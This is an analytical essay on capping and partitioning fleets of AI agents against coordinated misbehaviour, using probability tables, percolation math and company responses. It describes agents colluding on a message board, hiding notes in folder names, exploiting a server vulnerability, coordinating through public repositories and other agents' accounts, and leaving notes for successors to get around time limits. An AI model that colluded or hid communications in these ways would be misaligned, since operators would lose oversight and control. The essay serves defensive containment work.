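Halving the number of agents can make a plan more than 100,000 times less likely to get enough members. Suppose a plan needs 50 agents, and each agent joins independently with a probability of 5%. Among 1,000 agents, an average of 50 join, and the plan gets enough members 52% of the time. Among 500 agents, an average of 25 join, and the plan gets enough members only about once in 280,000 runs.

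The drop is steep because independent choices rarely add up to a number far from the average. With 500 agents, the standard deviation is about five, so 50 members would be five standard deviations above the average. A smaller cut, to 750 agents, has much less effect, and enough agents join the plan in about one run in 40.

Correlation removes most of this benefit. In every row of the table, an agent's average chance of joining is 5%, or very slightly more.

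| How the agents choose | 1,000 agents | 500 agents | 200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 52% | 1 in 280,000 | effectively zero |
| Independently, but in 1 run in 1,000 every copy joins | 52% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| In a fifth of runs, each joins with probability 25%; otherwise none join | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| Always alike | 5% | 5% | 5% |

When copies always choose alike, cutting their number from 1,000 to 200 changes nothing, because 200 willing copies are still four times as many as the plan needs. Halving the number of agents in the third row also has no effect, since about 125 of the remaining 500 join whenever the temptation arises.

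A cap below the critical number works however correlated the agents are. If a scheme needs 50 members, for example, 49 agents can't carry it out. Few large companies would accept such a low limit on all their agents. A partition is meant to give the same guarantee while letting a company run many more agents.

### Dividing agents into cells

Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents in 100 separate cells of 20, and agents in different cells can't communicate or share anything. A plan that needs 50 agents to work together can go ahead only if at least three cells combine, because two full cells have only 40 agents.

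Partitions are less effective against plans that need fewer agents, because each cell is a separate chance for such a plan to gather enough of them. The next table again assumes each agent joins independently with 5% probability.

| Agents the plan needs | Chance if all 2,000 can work together | Chance that at least one of 100 cells has enough members |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | practically certain | over 99.9% |
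| 5 | practically certain | 23% |
| 10 | practically certain | about 1 in 900,000 |
| 50 | practically certain | zero |

Only the last figure still holds when the agents' choices are correlated. If the members of each cell always choose alike and the cells choose independently, at least one cell has all 20 members willing in 99% of runs. An operator should therefore rely on the size of the cells, not on the low odds for plans that fit inside one.

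Partitions also do nothing against plans that don't require agents to work together. If a shared instruction leads every copy to send requests to one website, 2,000 agents in separate cells can overload it as easily as 2,000 in one group. Only a limit on the number of agents running, or on the traffic they can send, would help.

### When separate cells join up

In practice, cells are seldom perfectly separate. Two cells may have access to the same folder by mistake, or a tool may store one cell's files where another can read them. The 100 cells form 4,950 pairs. Suppose each pair has an accidental link with probability *p*, independently of the others.

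A cell then has links to about 99*p* other cells on average, each of those leads to about 99*p* more, and so on. If 99*p* is below 1, the chain soon dies out and the cells form many small clusters, but above 1 the chain can keep growing until it includes a large share of the cells. The change comes when *p* is near 1%, and the company then has only about 50 accidental links. Physicists call this effect *percolation*, after the way a liquid gets through a porous material only if enough of its holes connect.

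In a large random network with an average of *c* links per cell, the share *S* of cells in the largest cluster satisfies:

*S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*)

The term e^(−*cS*) is the probability that none of a cell's links leads into the large cluster. If *c* is 1 or less, the only solution is *S* = 0, so no cluster includes a substantial share of the cells. The last column of the table is calculated from this formula, so its values are approximate for a network of only 100 cells.

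| Chance that each pair has a link | Average number of links in the company | Chance that some three cells connect | Share of cells in the largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 34% | small |
| 0.2% | 10 | 77% | small |
| 1.4% | 69 | practically certain | 50% |
| 2% | 99 | practically certain | 79% |
| 3% | 149 | practically certain | 94% |

The number of links a company can tolerate depends on how its agents choose. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of joining, a plan that needs 50 members has an even chance of getting them only when about 1,000 agents can reach each other. That takes 50 connected cells, which requires a link probability of about 1.4%. If copies always choose alike, three connected cells are enough whenever the copies are willing. About five links in the whole company give a one in three chance of such a trio. Staying below the percolation threshold is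 therefore far from safe when the agents are copies of one model.

The average number of links can also be misleading. If 20 links are scattered at random among the 100 cells, most cells are isolated or linked to only one other. If all 20 run from a single coordinator's cell to 20 others, they connect 21 cells and 420 agents. In random networks where some cells have more links than others, a large cluster forms once the average of *k*² is more than twice the average of *k*, where *k* is a cell's number of links. In the coordinator example, the average of *k*² is 4.2 and the average of *k* is 0.4. Squaring gives most of the weight to the best-connected cells, and such hubs can also tip a population when few agents are committed.

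A shared store is even worse, because it links every pair of cells that can both read from it and write to it. Ten cells that share a store have 45 links between them, and 100 cells have 4,950. Removing one store, shared tool or coordinator can therefore do more to isolate cells than removing dozens of ordinary links.

In July, each cell was supposed to contain one agent, but a single server connected the cells. OpenAI had rebuilt that server days earlier, removing a login that the agents shared and blocking some functions they had abused. Agents then began passing notes in folder names. Public websites can also connect cells. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs at the UK AI Security Institute, and used accounts that other agents had created.

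### Mixing models, rotating members and shortening runs

Using a mix of models can make agents' behavior less correlated. Reid and colleagues advise companies to check which of their agents share a base model, training data or style of prompt, and to consider diversifying them. If the agents aren't partitioned into smaller groups, this may take more models than a company can find. Suppose 500 agents run on 20 models, with 25 copies of each, and a document makes every copy of one model join a coalition. If 5% of the other agents join anyway, the coalition has about 49 members, and a plan that needs 50 has nearly even odds of getting them.

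Mixing models works better inside cells. If each cell of 20 contains five copies of each of four models, the same document adds five members per cell, and the other 15 agents add 0.75 on average. A plan that needs 50 members then has to connect about nine cells instead of three. Mixing fails if the document affects several models alike, which is plausible given the evidence on shared mistakes.

Anderson argues that a monitor should come from a different model family than the agents it watches, partly because many agents may come across the same harmful text or file in a shared environment and go wrong together. Anderson says that monitors are usually different models from the agents but seldom come from a different family.

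Companies can also vary the agents' situations. Agents with impossible tasks dominated the July message board. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that testers check beforehand that every task can be solved. This would remove a motive that hundreds of agents shared, without reducing the number of agents.

Rotation helps against collusion that depends on agents knowing their partners in advance. Suppose the company picks its nine reviewers at random from a pool of 100 just before each vote. Five dishonest agents are no longer enough, because they are unlikely to all be on the panel. The coalition needs 50 of the 100 agents for even odds of a majority. With 20, it controls a panel only 1.5% of the time. But if those 20 can keep resubmitting the same false verdict to new panels, they have better than even odds of getting it approved at least once in 50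 attempts, so the company should also limit repeat votes.

Rotating agents between cells is riskier. If each of the 100 cells sends one agent to another cell with its memory intact, each cell gains two links on average, twice the percolation threshold. Starting a new agent, or erasing the old one's memory before the move, is safer.

Shorter runs increase the number of agents needed for long jobs. The hidden software that 20 agents could write in two days would need 40 agents if the company ended every session after one day. Shorter runs also give agents less time to find one another, and in July agents that did more reasoning were more likely to use the board. Reid and colleagues suggest a related limit on how much of a discussion agents can remember, because false agreement tends to build up over many rounds.

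However, an agent can get around a time limit by leaving notes for a successor, as the founder of the July board did. Short runs also leave more agents near the end of their sessions at any moment, so more of them have little to lose from a risky trial.

### Objections to limiting numbers

A company can't tell whether its cap is low enough without knowing the critical number. That number is unknown even for the July attack, and it tends to fall as models improve. If a better model reduces it from 50 to 25, a company with 500 agents faces a 53% chance that enough will join, about the same as with 1,000 agents before. If the number stays at 50 but each agent's chance of joining rises from 5% to 10%, the odds are also about even.

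A company could run different-sized groups of agents in a sandbox, give them an opportunity to misbehave, and set its cap well below the size of the smallest group that succeeds. It would have to repeat the tests for every new model. The tests could also miss rare triggers, so they would support only a rough limit with a wide margin.

Caps and partitions don't stop a strategy that needs only one agent. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a file, cutting the number of agents from 1,000 to 500 lowers the chance of at least one leak from 9.5% to 4.9%. The risk falls only in proportion to the work the company gives up, and requiring a second approval would usually cost less.

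Large groups of agents are also useful, and companies won't readily do without them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that the downside of not deploying agents is growing as they take on work that once required a person or a team. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a team of 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier effort by a researcher and dozens of agents took 11 days, used three times as many output tokens and produced a proof seven times as long. The larger team also had advantages unrelated to its size, including a newer model and 47 results from the earlier proof.

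A partition hinders work less when the work divides easily. In Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, agents searching the core code did about as well per token whether or not they could communicate. Anderson expects real attacks to benefit more from coordination than that search did, partly because many agents can act before defenders respond. If so, a partition could hinder an attack much more than it hinders ordinary work of this kind.

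The proof of Fermat's theorem is a harder case because its parts depend on one another. In the earlier effort, agents failed at first when they lost track of the state of the project. A company could let cells exchange only finished results in a fixed format, like the structured handoffs Reid and colleagues recommend to prevent misunderstandings. This would make a conspiracy harder but not impossible, since agents that can hide messages in folder names might also hide them in the fields of a form.

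Finally, one company's cap doesn't bind others. Agents from several companies can meet on the public internet, and a competitor may refuse to limit its own. A cap still protects the systems of the company that adopts it, and the July attack involved a single developer's agents. A cap that covered every operator would need a reliable way to count agents. But Reid and colleagues point out that no authority can issue identities to all the agents on the internet, so an agent can leave and return under a new name.

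### What companies and governments have done

The 1,000-agent team is an example of how a leading developer handled large numbers of agents in late 2026. Martin reports that each agent worked in its own sandbox with no internet access. It could reach only the model, a shared database and a shared code repository, all through a gateway. One automated check examined every command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed the team's actions afterwards. Separate sandboxes also solved a practical problem, because a single machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power in more than half of the 100-agent runs.

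This design separated the team from the rest of the world but not its members from each other. All 1,000 agents ran the same model, could use the same database and worked towards the same theorem, so they formed one very large cell. One agent led the other 999, which made it a hub. A coalition of 50 could have formed inside the team, but it would still have had to get past the checks and the gateway to do harm elsewhere. The design therefore relied on containment and monitoring for protection, not on the number of agents.

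After the July attack, OpenAI also concentrated on isolation. It began to require virtual machines for high-risk model code, with one layer of network controls around each sandbox and an independent layer around the wider computing cluster. It set out to isolate, restrict or replace the services that agents share, so that these services couldn't provide another way out. It also planned more training and testing of how models respond to other agents over unverified channels, but its plan doesn't limit the number of agents.

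In August, Anthropic described similar steps. After finding that some of its tests relied on a single layer of defence, it added several more layers. It also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, required internal services to verify each other's identity, and retired some shared services. It asked outside organisations to use sealed sandboxes and real-time monitoring when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. None of these measures limits the number of agents either.

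The percolation result supports this emphasis on shared services. Agents on a common server remain fully connected even if their number is halved, but removing the server may leave them with no connection. This approach depends on finding the connections, however, and OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown vulnerability in their server.

OpenAI is also building tools that can stop tests by type of agent, task or workload. A fast shutdown can cap the size of a coalition. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The July board took three hours to attract 53 agents, so a pause in the first hour would probably have caught a much smaller group. But people still have to act on the alarm, and on June 27, when an alert led OpenAI's staff to an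 earlier message board, the team on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Public proposals have been less specific about numbers. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded the report by Reid and colleagues, which appeared in August. Besides a mix of models, it discusses circuit breakers, which automatically halt or slow agents when activity crosses a threshold. These can limit the damage from a large group without capping its size. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it proposes no legal cap. It is unclear whether any country's law limits how many agents a company may run.

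Anthropic has called for a lawful, verifiable, industry-wide mechanism for "coordinated pacing". The proposal concerns how fast companies advance, and Anthropic has not suggested a common limit on parallel agents. Such a limit would have to specify which agents to count. A rule based on the total would treat 1,000 agents with one shared database the same as 50 sealed cells of 20, although only the first group could assemble a coalition of 50. A rule based on the largest number of agents that can reach one another would distinguish them, but inspectors would have to find hidden links as well as official ones.
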